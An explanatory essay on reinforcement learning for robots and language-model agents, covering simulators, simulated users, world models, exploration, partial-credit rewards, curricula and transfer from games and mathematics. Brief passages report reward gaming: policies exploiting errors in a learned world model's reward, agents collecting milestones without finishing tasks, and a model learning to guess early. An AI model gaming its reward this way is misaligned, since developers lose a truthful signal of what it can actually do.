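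Researchers at ETH Zurich improved the simulator for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Their equations described the robot's body well but its motors badly, so they recorded the real motors, trained a small neural network to predict their behaviour, and added it to the simulator. They also varied the simulated robot's physical properties. With the resulting policy, the real robot ran faster than it ever had. Training in simulation has since become a standard way to teach legged robots to walk.

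RL is less established for robots that handle objects. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Kyle Vedder reports that laboratories mostly train these robots by imitation and have people correct their mistakes. He says this leaves the robots unreliable and would require more human correction for every new task. He calls making RL work the field's last research problem. He predicts, but does not demonstrate, that the solution will be "real to sim to real", in which engineers build a conventional physics simulation from a real scene, train the robot in it and then return the robot to the real world.

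Vedder also reports that GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks without special training. He attributes this to pretraining on first-person recordings of people's activities and recordings of robots that people controlled remotely. The result is therefore a success for large-scale imitation and provides little evidence about RL.

Training on the real machine avoids the question of fidelity. In 2025 Luo, Xu and colleagues at Berkeley reported that robot arms could learn tasks such as fitting components to a circuit board almost perfectly in one to two and a half hours of practice. Each policy started from human demonstrations, and a person corrected it during training. A network trained on camera images judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The human guidance made such short training possible, but each task needed its own training session.

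### Customers played by language models

People are harder to simulate than motors because nobody has equations for their behaviour, so developers usually ask a language model to play the person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how simulated customers differ from people by giving the same 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated customers. The people role-played travellers and shoppers, and all of them dealt with the same AI agent.

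The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. With most general-purpose simulators it did better, and its success rate reached 77.8%. Messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulators, show some of the reasons:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

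Simulated customers tended to give their order numbers and other details right away, and they seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. An agent trained on them would get little practice at drawing out missing information or calming an angry customer.

The benchmark's automatic score also matched people's opinions poorly. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it marked as successes to be failed or only partly successful. A more faithful simulated customer would therefore not be enough if training still used this score as the reward.

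Better language models were not reliably better at imitating people. When Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to behave more like the participants, some of its habits became more realistic, but overall it resembled the participants less. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) found no consistent advantage in training an agent with a simulated user of 120 billion parameters instead of 20 billion, although each version was run only once.

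In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants with RL on different simulated users and then tested them on real ones. Each training run used the same initial 3-billion-parameter assistant, the same method and the same AI judges to supply the reward. One simulated user was a language model told to role-play. Another was a copy of that model trained further on messages that real people had written to chatbots.

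In a test with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-player won 51% of comparisons with the original assistant, so people noticed no improvement even though its reward had risen in training. The assistant trained with the more realistic user won 58% against the original and 57% against the other trained assistant. The first assistant's failure is the same kind that occurs when self-play settles on conventions no human partner shares, and data from real people partly corrected it.

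The researchers then varied the size of the simulators and had AI judges compare the resulting assistants on real users' requests. Larger simulators produced clearly better assistants only when they were trained on real messages. With those simulators, the assistant's win rate over the original was about 68% at both 7 and 14 billion parameters and 75% at 32 billion. A larger role-player brought no clear improvement.

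Realistic simulated users mattered most in creative writing, role-play and editing, and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. A mathematics problem has the same answer however the user asks it, so a poorly simulated user does little harm. In negotiation, however, the other person's behaviour largely decides the outcome.

*UserRL* (2025), however, reports that models trained with simulated users tended to do better in two guessing games when real people replaced the simulated ones. But only five people took part, and the researchers call the test preliminary. All five were doctoral students in computer science, who may be unusually helpful partners for a language model.

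### Practising inside a learned model

A world model is a neural network that learns from data to predict how an environment will respond to each action. Once trained, it can serve as the practice environment. The simulated user that Suh and colleagues trained on real messages is a world model of a person. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, treats simulated users as a separate case because people are unpredictable, have their own preferences and often don't say what they want.

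Patel's essay illustrates the appeal of simulated practice with EfficientZero, a successor to AlphaZero. After two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human novice who had played for as long. It learns this fast by rehearsing dozens of imagined moves for every real one. Patel suggests that future language models might do the same with their experience at work, which he calls "dreaming", but he admits that this is much more speculative because the world is harder to model than a game.

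In 2025 Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained an agent entirely inside a world model that had learned from recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft. In the actual game, the agent mined a diamond, which takes a long chain of preparatory steps, in fewer than 1% of attempts. The world model was accurate enough for the agent to learn the whole sequence, but evidently not to complete it reliably.

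*MIMESIS* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to simulate users and used it in place of GPT-5.5 as an agent's training partner. The switch raised the agent's average score with nine other simulated users from 26.1 to 29.5, and the agent improved with every one of them. This is good evidence that it had not merely adapted to its training partner. But the nine testers were also models, and Suh and colleagues' results show why a test with people is still needed.

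World models can also predict rewards, as the "research world model" did for proposals about training AI. Like the tokamak simulator, they need a safeguard against exploitation, because a learned model tends to be least accurate where it had the least training data, and optimizing for reward is likely to lead the policy there.

### What a practice environment costs

Building realistic computer tasks by hand takes a lot of skilled labour. Wang and colleagues estimate that an expert needs hours to write a single task with its starting state and scoring program. For *OSWorld 2.0*, two people independently completed each task before the researchers accepted it. The median completion time was 1.6 hours, so checking a typical task took more than three hours, on top of designing it. The researchers also built 31 websites for the benchmark, because live sites change their layout, block bots and can't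 be reset to an earlier state.

Coding models have made simpler environments very cheap. Chae and colleagues cloned websites in an average of 83.5 minutes and for an average of $3.60 each, including debugging and about 50 tasks per site. The software environments that Fu and colleagues built from real projects cost about $20 each. Chae and colleagues discarded 39 of the 136 sites they tried to clone. If the $3.60 is an average over all 136 attempts, each usable site cost about $5.

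The clones only approximate real sites. Human testers found that 90% of the clones' functions worked, but search worked only 81% of the time. The scoring programs were right in 76% of the cases the testers checked. Most of the scoring errors arose because resetting a site filled its database with different random contents, so the stored answer no longer matched. This lack of replayability made the reward wrong. Running the scoring programs again could detect and fix these errors.

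Other gaps would cost more to close. The clones leave out payment, so an agent can't use them to practise the last step of Patel's checkout. Sites that depend on video or large documents need extra infrastructure or dummy files. In specialised business software, much of what the simulator must reproduce is the rules of the work, which screenshots do not show. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes a partnership with a maker of contract-management software to turn difficult contracting work into training tasks. For environments like these, the main expense is likely to be the time of people who know the work.

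## Exploration: whether training ever meets a success

Even in a perfectly faithful practice environment, an agent learns nothing if none of its attempts succeeds, and this risk grows quickly with the length of the task. If an agent takes the right step 95% of the time and one wrong step ruins the attempt, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time (0.95^20) and a 100-step task 0.6% of the time (0.95^100).

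RL learns from a problem only when some attempts at it score better than others. If the chance of success is p, the chance that all G attempts get the same score is

p^G + (1 − p)^G,

as *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) notes. With 16 attempts, this is less than 0.1% for the 20-step task, so nearly every problem gives the learner something to compare. For the 100-step task it is 91%, which means that about nine problems in ten show no success at all.

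The calculation is too pessimistic where an agent can notice and undo mistakes, as programmers constantly do. A small gain in reliability also makes a large difference on long tasks. At 99% reliability per step, the agent completes the 100-step task 37% of the time, about as often as it completed the 20-step task at 95%.

### Why sixteen failures teach nothing

If a model fails all 16 attempts, making them all less likely would discourage the good steps along with the bad ones and would not show the model what to do instead.

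Many training recipes therefore discard problems on which every attempt scores the same. These problems add nothing to the update, but including them in the average shrinks the update by an amount that varies between batches. Khatri and colleagues found that dropping them raised the ceiling on the pass rate. They also permanently removed any problem that the model had solved in at least 90% of attempts, because easy problems usually stay easy.

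Discarding a failed problem doesn't recover the compute used on it. One alternative is to attempt the problem more times. The training program in *Knowledge in the Harness* gave 16 attempts to tasks that the agent had failed all four times, and only five to tasks that it always solved. Of 112 tasks that the agent had failed all four times, 70 then had both successes and failures. At a success rate of 0.6%, however, an agent needs about 117 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

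*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that models perform worse when a larger share of their training problems have no correct attempt, with a correlation of −0.86. This doesn't show that the failed problems cause the worse performance, since a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

### How games kept success within reach

Self-play avoids the problem of never meeting a success because the opponent is about as good as the learner. If each side wins half the time, the chance that 16 games all end the same way is about 0.003%.

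But an evenly matched opponent doesn't guarantee that the learner will try everything worth trying. In StarCraft II, a player has around 10^26 possible actions at each moment, and a good strategy may take thousands of actions to work. Vinyals and colleagues therefore first trained AlphaStar to imitate nearly a million recorded human games, which was enough to put it above 84% of ranked players. During RL, they penalised it for straying far from human play and rewarded it for following opening plans taken from human games.

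OpenAI gave its Dota 2 program shaped rewards, which are extra points for progress towards the goal, such as collecting gold or destroying a tower. In 2018 it also trained a one-against-one version on wins and losses alone. That version learned about ten times more slowly and reached the standard of semi-professional players, below OpenAI's best program. Self-play could evidently find good strategies in this smaller game without shaped rewards.

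Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with no opponent, gives no points until the player has climbed ladders, jumped over a skull and fetched a key. DeepMind's 2015 program, which played many Atari games better than people, scored zero. In 2019 Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber solved much of the problem with Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, restores the game to that point, tries random actions from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. A second stage trains a network to repeat the best sequences of actions despite random disturbances, because a memorised sequence would fail at the first small change. Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points, nearly four times the previous best.

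Software has versions of most of these aids. Containers let an agent return to an exact earlier state, as Go-Explore does, and GitHub holds millions of human solutions, though it records finished changes more often than false starts. Science has fewer aids, because papers leave out most failed experiments and nobody can restore a used sample. In negotiation, self-play supplies an equally skilled opponent, but talks with a real counterpart can't be reset, since the counterpart remembers earlier offers. Shaped rewards are possible in almost any field where someone can define progress.

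### A language model explores what it already knows

Pretraining gives a language model far more human examples than AlphaStar had. The model then explores by writing varied attempts at a problem, and pretraining largely determines what those attempts contain.

*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) shows this limit in a web agent with 4 billion parameters. RL brought no clear improvement on tasks the agent had already mastered. The researchers then chose ten tasks on which the agent did better when it varied its actions at random than when it always took the most likely one. On these tasks, where varied attempts already produced some successes, the same method raised the success rate from 20% to 42%. The gain is uncertain because it comes from the best of six configurations and only 50 test episodes.

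Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL in mathematics, programming and questions about images to test whether RL does more than make existing abilities reliable. After RL, the models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

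RL can raise Pass@1 while lowering Pass@256 because the two measures depend on different problems. Suppose a model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 1%, and RL raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average Pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, but average Pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

With enough attempts, a model may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. To check this, the researchers read solutions to 25 of the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of them and the RL model for 23, so luck doesn't explain the result. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one's reasoning raised its pass rate at every number of attempts.

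*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this view on a smaller scale. After RL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29 school mathematics problems that it had previously got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. When the researchers sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. These problems were fairly easy for it, since a single sampled answer was right 23.5% of the time. The study also found a modest improvement in reasoning after longer training.

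However, a model trained with ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long RL runs from Nvidia researchers, found solutions that the original model had not, particularly on puzzles where the original did badly. According to Khatri and colleagues, the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks, with safeguards to keep its answers varied and its training stable.

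### Fewer strategies, wider coverage on some tasks

In October 2026 Cheng and colleagues used the runs behind their scaling formulas to examine this disagreement. They had trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, two openly available models, on 48,000 mathematics problems. They had also trained a second copy of Qwen on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. To measure what each model could solve, they collected 1,024 answers to every question in six benchmarks. These are the results for Qwen before and after RL on mathematics alone:

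| Benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics contest) | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
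| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

Pass@1 rose on every benchmark, but Pass@1024 rose on three and fell on three. The two AIME results are weak evidence for either side, because each contest has 30 questions and each change comes from two of them. On AIME 2024, the original model had answered one of the two lost questions correctly three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. GPQA questions are multiple-choice, so a model that guessed would eventually get all of them right. For a few questions, Qwen chose a wrong answer every time after RL.

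The change was larger on BoxNet, a task that requires planning how to move coloured boxes to their targets, sometimes through an intermediate square. Qwen's coverage rose from 34 to 51 of the 100 questions, and to 67 when its training included programming. Gemma's coverage rose from 16 to 30, even though its Pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. On one question, Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts before RL and succeeded in 749 afterwards.

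Some losses were just as large. The original Qwen solved a programming problem about sums of differences in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After RL on mathematics and programming, every program it wrote for that problem exceeded the time limit.

Cheng and colleagues then compared the strategies Qwen used before and after RL on mathematics, taking 16 answers per question from each version on 240 questions from six benchmarks. Another AI model described the strategy in every answer and grouped the descriptions, without being shown which version wrote each answer. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies, while all 16 answers after RL used the same efficient search.

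After RL, 487 of the 3,840 answers (12.7%) used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, the original model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 answers after RL used a binary search. This doesn't prove that RL created these strategies, because 16 answers can miss a strategy that the original model uses only occasionally. If it used a strategy in 5% of its answers, there would be a 44% chance that none of the 16 contained it.

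The researchers explain both kinds of result with a model that first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. RL makes strategies that worked on the training problems more likely, and this preference spreads to similar new problems. In the idealised limit of their theory, the chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new problem becomes

(original probability of favoured strategies that work) / (original probability of all favoured strategies).

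RL can change a model's chance of success without adding any new strategy. Suppose the original model chooses strategy A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, and that training eliminates A but keeps B and C in the same ratio. If only C works on a new problem, the chance of choosing it rises from 1% to 10%. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts then rises from 15% to 81%, assuming the model carries out C correctly. If only A works, the chance of success falls to zero.

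This account fits both earlier findings. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems that the original models could solve with enough attempts, so RL could do more harm by suppressing a rare but useful strategy. ProRL's gains came on puzzles that the original model rarely solved, where amplifying such a strategy could help more. But the theory assumes a fixed set of strategies from the start, so it shows only that reweighting could be enough to explain the results, not that RL teaches no new strategies.

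### Credit for part of the work

The clearest evidence that RL can go beyond what repeated attempts would find comes from Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wrote a new programming language for the game, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model solved no puzzle in 128 attempts at each, and RL with a pass/fail reward made no progress.

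The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests that its program passed. It improved for about 100 steps, then plateaued with almost no complete solutions. When they switched this partly trained model to the pass/fail reward, its rate of complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100%. A scaling curve fitted to the first 400 steps would have predicted failure. But all the puzzles in the family depended on one key idea, which is seldom true of a real software project.

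Most tasks don't come with tests that grade partial success. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) takes its milestones from changes that a program can detect, such as picking up an object in a simulated house or reaching the right page in a simulated shop. An agent trained this way may learn to collect milestones without finishing the task.

A classical method avoids this. It gives each situation s a number Φ(s) for how promising it is, and adds

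γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

to the reward for each step, where γ is a discount on later rewards. An agent that makes progress, loses it and makes it again gains nothing, because the losses cancel the gains. Under standard conditions, the best behaviour stays the same. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) borrows the idea but leaves out the discount and makes other changes, and it acknowledges that the guarantee no longer applies.

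Another approach, from *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026), is to divide a worked solution into intermediate results and reward each part of an attempt for the new results it reaches. Reaching the final answer counts as reaching all of them, so a model loses no reward by finding a shorter route. The paper also shows that with a pass/fail reward, the useful signal shrinks as p^(n/2), where p is the chance of getting each of n parts right. The number of attempts needed for an equally clear signal therefore grows as 1/p^n. At p = 95%, going from 20 parts to 100 takes about 60 times as many attempts.

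The researchers tested the method with a 1.7-billion-parameter model on computer-generated mathematics problems of increasing length:

| Steps from the given facts to the answer | Before RL | Pass/fail reward | Credit for each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.4% | 68.4% | 65.2% |
| 16 | 5.6% | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| 24 | 5.6% | 9.1% | 19.1% |

Partial credit didn't help on the short problems, where training with a pass/fail reward already produced successes. It helped most on 16-step problems, though the model still failed more than half of them. On ordinary mathematics the advantage was small, with 45.9% of new test problems solved against 44.1% for standard RL, and on a 2025 contest partial credit did slightly worse. Partial credit did lead to progress on problems that a larger model had never solved in 16 attempts, while pass/fail rewards led to none.

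Unexpectedly, a model limited to 4,000-token answers during training later did better on long answers than one limited to 8,000. With the larger limit, the model could occasionally finish, and it learned to guess early instead of working through the problem.

### Easier problems and borrowed steps

A curriculum orders problems by difficulty so that the learner always has some it can partly solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, built a curriculum from the model's own results. They gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem and recorded when it first succeeded. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems at or just beyond its limit and trained it on solutions from a stronger model. Then they ran RL on a range of problems, including enough that the model could solve to produce a reward signal.

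Across five models, the curriculum raised average Pass@256 on mathematics by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The original models had failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable. But the number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so the models must also have lost the ability to solve 38 others. With one of the five models, ordinary RL beat the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks. The stronger model's solutions may explain part of the gain, since Yue and colleagues had already found that imitation widens the range of problems a model can solve.

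Programs can also generate the easier problems, as they did for AlphaProof. Sun and colleagues generated their 742 training puzzles from templates. In software, generated tasks have helped less. The environments that EnvHarness adapted to its agent were barely better than the originals.

Another method brings Go-Explore's saved states to software. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Every Rollout Fails*, trained agents on tasks where one model's attempts averaged 84 steps. When every attempt at a task fails, a stronger model picks a point in one of them from which the attempt could still succeed. The program restores the container to that point, and the stronger model writes three alternative short stretches of work. The learner continues from each stretch three times and trains only on the stretches that led it to a success. In one case, a failed attempt had fixed a division by zero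 for the example in the issue but not in the underlying code. The learner succeeded in all three continuations from one stretch, one from another and none from the last.

Standard RL solved 8.1% of the training tasks that the learner had initially failed, and the new method solved 18.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 25.7% with the new method and 15.9% with standard RL. A newer and much stronger learner gained less, scoring 61.2% with the new method and 58.4% with standard RL.

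Asking the stronger model for complete solutions produced a success on more of the failed tasks, 55% against 31%, but the learner then solved fewer of them itself. Hou and colleagues suggest that the stronger model's long solutions pass through situations the learner would never reach alone. Much of the improvement still depends on having a stronger model. When the 8-billion-parameter model first imitated the stronger model's successful solutions and then trained with standard RL, it scored 24.4%, only slightly below the new method. A developer whose own model is already the strongest would need people, or some other source, to supply the missing steps.

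## Whether skill from games and other checkable tasks carries over to the rest

If a model never succeeds at tasks in one field, its developer might hope that training it in another field will give it the skill it lacks. AlphaZero could not transfer skill this way because it needed a separate network for each game. A language model handles every task as text with the same parameters, so practice at one kind of work might improve another. The simplest test is to train a model only on games or mathematics and then try it on other kinds of tasks.

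### A hundred games, then puzzles

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) turned more than 360 mazes, dungeon adventures, arcade games and puzzles into grids of text characters with a legend for the symbols. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 100 of these at once, for 100 updates of 1,024 episodes each. Its average score on new levels of the same games rose from 0.012 to 0.319, out of a maximum of 1.

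They then tested the model on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that a program generates and checks. It answered 56.04% correctly before training and 63.48% afterwards. Two more copies of the original model were trained the same way, one on 100 mathematics problems and the other on 100 programming problems instead of the games, and scored 62.29% and 58.98% respectively.

The researchers conclude that games can teach reasoning that transfers better than what mathematics or code teaches. But the game-trained model's lead over the mathematics model was just 1.19 points, and it appeared only when each answer could run to 32,000 tokens. The mathematics model was ahead with limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the difference at 16,000 was within the margin of error. The mathematics model also solved slightly more problems at least once in three attempts. Each kind of training was run only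 once, so a repeat might reverse the order.

The comparison also favours games because a game can generate new levels indefinitely, while the mathematics model practised on the same 100 problems. If its training also lasted 100 updates, it saw each problem about 32 times. Its reward levelled off early, and a larger set of problems might have taught it more.

The gains were mostly largest on the puzzles that look like the games. This table gives the accuracy before and after game training, with a limit of 16,000 tokens for the Reasoning Gym answers:

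| Test | Before | After training on games |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym: ARC (find the rule that transforms a grid) | 38.2% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning Gym: games | 47.9% | 60.1% |
| Reasoning Gym: graphs | 78.2% | 86.9% |
| Reasoning Gym: algebra | 71.0% | 79.2% |
| Reasoning Gym: cognition | 37.9% | 40.6% |
| Reasoning Gym: geometry | 50.7% | 53.3% |
| MathArena (mathematics contests) | 78.6% | 78.4% |
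| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro (software) | 8.0% | 8.9% |

The last three rows are too noisy to show a change in either direction. The fall on SWE-bench Verified, for example, comes from 12 tasks out of 500.

Resemblance can't fully explain the gain, because algebra has little to do with mazes and still improved by eight points. Part of the gain may come from learning to finish answers within the token limit. The untrained model hit the 32,000-token limit on 22.55% of its answers, compared with 6.54% after game training, and the average answer shrank from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. During the games, the model had to choose each move within 4,096 tokens. The habit of finishing is useful and did transfer, but it is different from reasoning better. Mathematics and code training also reduced unfinished answers, so this habit doesn't explain the differences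 between the three kinds of training.

Whatever the cause, the puzzles closely resemble the games. A program generates both, the prompt states everything the model needs to know, and one exact check determines the result. A GitHub issue has only the check, and the previous sections showed how unreliable that can be.

### What exactly a game teaches

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) reports a similar limit on transfer in an older 7-billion-parameter model. RL on Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto targets, raised the model's score from 9.0 to 29.5 on a two-dimensional version of the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld, and from 7.0 to 19.1 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Its score on school mathematics barely changed, from 89.5 to 89.0, and its score on writing database queries fell from 25.0 to 17.5. Training on a simplified Tetris had the same effects, but most were smaller.

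On a text version of Blocksworld, the Sokoban-trained model scored 64.1, compared with 64.7 before training. If it had become a better planner in general, that score should have risen too. The model more likely learned to work with spatial layouts. That doesn't explain the improvement on the shop task, which has no grid, but both the shop and Sokoban require the model to give valid commands and read the responses over many turns.

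Games can also help with pictures. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that takes in images on two tasks. In Snake, it picked the best and worst next move for a snake competing with another on a 10×10 board. In Rotation, it judged whether someone had turned an object by 90 or 180 degrees. It saw no mathematics problems during RL, yet its scores rose on several tests:

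| Test | Before | After Snake and Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with diagrams | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| Geometry | 44.8% | 57.1% |
| Arithmetic about pictures of blocks | 54.9% | 81.7% |
| University subjects, with images | 45.7% | 47.7% |

The controls are good. Training on Snake with random labels in place of the right moves gave an average of 49.4% over the first three tests, compared with 49.1% for the untrained model and 62.3% for training with the correct labels. Imitating the same Snake data without RL lowered the average to 47.2%. The gains also matched the skills each game uses, since Snake helped more with coordinates and Rotation helped more with angles and lengths.

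Other details make the result less surprising. The prompts for Snake included hints written by another model, such as calculating distances on the grid, and without them the average was 59.5%. So the prompts supplied a little of the mathematics. The large gain on the block pictures isn't specific to games, because six other models trained on visual reasoning problems all improved there too. Xie and colleagues also report that their model beat a mathematics-trained model by 28.7 points in geometry. But the mathematics-trained model scored 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests, where the untrained model scored 45.6%, and this looks more like a problem with the format of its answers than a weakness in geometry. On mathematics with diagrams, the game-trained and mathematics-trained models scored almost the same.

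*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to AlphaZero's method by having language models play noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a simple trading game against themselves. It then tested them on eight benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and science. A 4-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained before the games rose from an average of 34.0% to 44.5%, and an 8-billion one from 39.5% to 49.6%.

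Training on poker alone raised the smaller model to 43.4%, nearly the full gain. Imitating 25,000 recorded games by a stronger model raised it to 39.7%, so more than half of the improvement didn't need self-play. Models that had already been trained further after pretraining gained much less. One from Meta rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and one that had learned from a strong reasoning model rose from 60.4% to 61.8%. A model fresh from pretraining has not yet learned to work through a problem before answering, and almost any exercise that rewards careful thought may teach it that. Every commercial model is past this stage, so the gains of one or two points better indicate how much games could improve them.

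A separate AI model looked for reasoning habits in the games and in the mathematics answers. Working through cases one by one appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics answers. Calculating expected values, which poker demands, appeared in 78% of the games but 28% of the answers. The model that had practised only the trading game won 55.8% of the time against the other two specialists at a new game of deception, but 1.1% at a dice game. The method in *Stratagem* (2026) is meant to widen the transfer by giving more credit to games in which the reasoning is abstract, and its largest gains were in contest mathematics.

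### From mathematics to law and medicine

Most RL for language models uses mathematics and code, so transfer from these matters more in practice. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 publicly available models with their pre-RL versions on 16 benchmarks. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the fields they were trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere. Three very large falls pull down the average outside the trained fields, but the median change there was still a loss of 2.5 points, and only six of the 18 models improved. Eight models got worse even in the fields they were trained on, which suggests that some of the training runs were poor.

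Hu and colleagues then ran a cleaner experiment. They trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems, with one copy trained on mathematics, one on code and one on other subjects. Mathematics training improved mathematics and code but lowered scores in law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. Code training also lowered those scores. Oddly, the third model improved at mathematics but got worse at the kind of question it was trained on. Hu and colleagues suggest that less structured reasoning includes structured reasoning. It could also be that checks on the third model's training questions are less reliable, so it learned general habits from them but little about the subjects.

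Training a model on mathematics doesn't always make it worse in other fields. After the same mathematics training, a 3-billion-parameter model gained 1.4 points outside mathematics, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 1.8. But the gap between the field the models were trained on and other fields widened as training continued, and larger versions of the same models did not generalise better.

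Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found that practising mathematics and practising logic puzzles each help with the other, but that practising mathematics can make a model worse at programming. Their 7-billion-parameter model's programming score fell from 67.46% to 60.60% after it practised ordinary mathematics, and to 29.59% after it practised only an arithmetic game. A version that had already had supervised training lost only about two points after practising the same game. Some of the apparent damage from RL comes from the format of the answers, since code training led one model to give answers in other subjects that the scoring program couldn't extract.

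RL does less harm to a model's other abilities than imitation does. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that a model trained with RL on mathematics alone kept a more even mix of other abilities than one trained on worked examples, though its gains outside mathematics were limited.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a much more encouraging result. It trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict how a computer would respond to commands typed in a terminal. The model's score on terminals rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose in three environments it had not practised, from 52.0 to 63.5 for software projects, 20.2 to 32.0 for web search and 53.5 to 58.5 for calls to outside tools. The paper takes this as a sign of general knowledge about how environments behave. But the gains appeared within ten training steps, which is very fast for acquiring new knowledge, so they may partly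 reflect the model learning what a good prediction looks like. Predicting the results of an agent's actions is also a different task from choosing those actions.

### The bet on general agents

These experiments are small, and the leading companies are betting on something much larger. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the essay by Dwarkesh Patel, describes the bet as training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments until the result is a general agent. The argument needs four things to be true:

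- Developers can make checkable tasks in vast numbers.
- Training on them builds general skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes.
- Those skills are enough for work that nobody can check quickly.
- The agent can learn whatever else it needs within one session.

### Making enough tasks

The claim about numbers is the safest. Fu and colleagues paid $20 for each software environment. At that price, a million would cost $20 million, which is little for a large AI company. Reflection already had about a million tasks for one training run.

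Patel objects that the supply of training environments is uneven. He asks what environment would teach a model to build a business, win court cases or help a candidate win an election. Each has a clear result, but it may take years to arrive, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with different speeches. People who favour the bet reply that an agent doesn't need to practise elections if it has learned to plan, test ideas and correct itself in other settings. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the bet depend on how far those skills carry over, and adding more tasks can't settle that.

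### Skills that survive a harder problem

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, show how a model can have a skill that doesn't carry over to other tasks. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model short programs that turn one string of digits into another, and asked it to find inputs that would produce a given output. Working backwards through the program is a better method than guessing whole strings and testing them.

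The researchers trained the model on 18 such programs and tested it on six others. On new problems of the familiar kind, it was right about 90% of the time and worked backwards in 85% of its answers. The researchers then made the problems harder by lengthening the strings, asking for more solutions, or using programs whose output differs in length from the input. On the three hardest sets, the model worked backwards less than half the time and often guessed until it reached the limit on its response length. Its accuracy was 6% on the programs that change the length. The model had earned its rewards in training legitimately, by using the right method, but it often dropped that method when the problems looked different.

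Adding another kind of task undid much of the damage. Half of the new training mixture consisted of programs where each output has only one possible input. These were not clearly harder, and they were less like the difficult test problems, which ask for several solutions. Yet the model used the better method almost twice as often on the difficult tests, and its accuracy rose substantially. Pang and Wang argue that working backwards succeeds more reliably when there is only one answer, so training reinforces it more.

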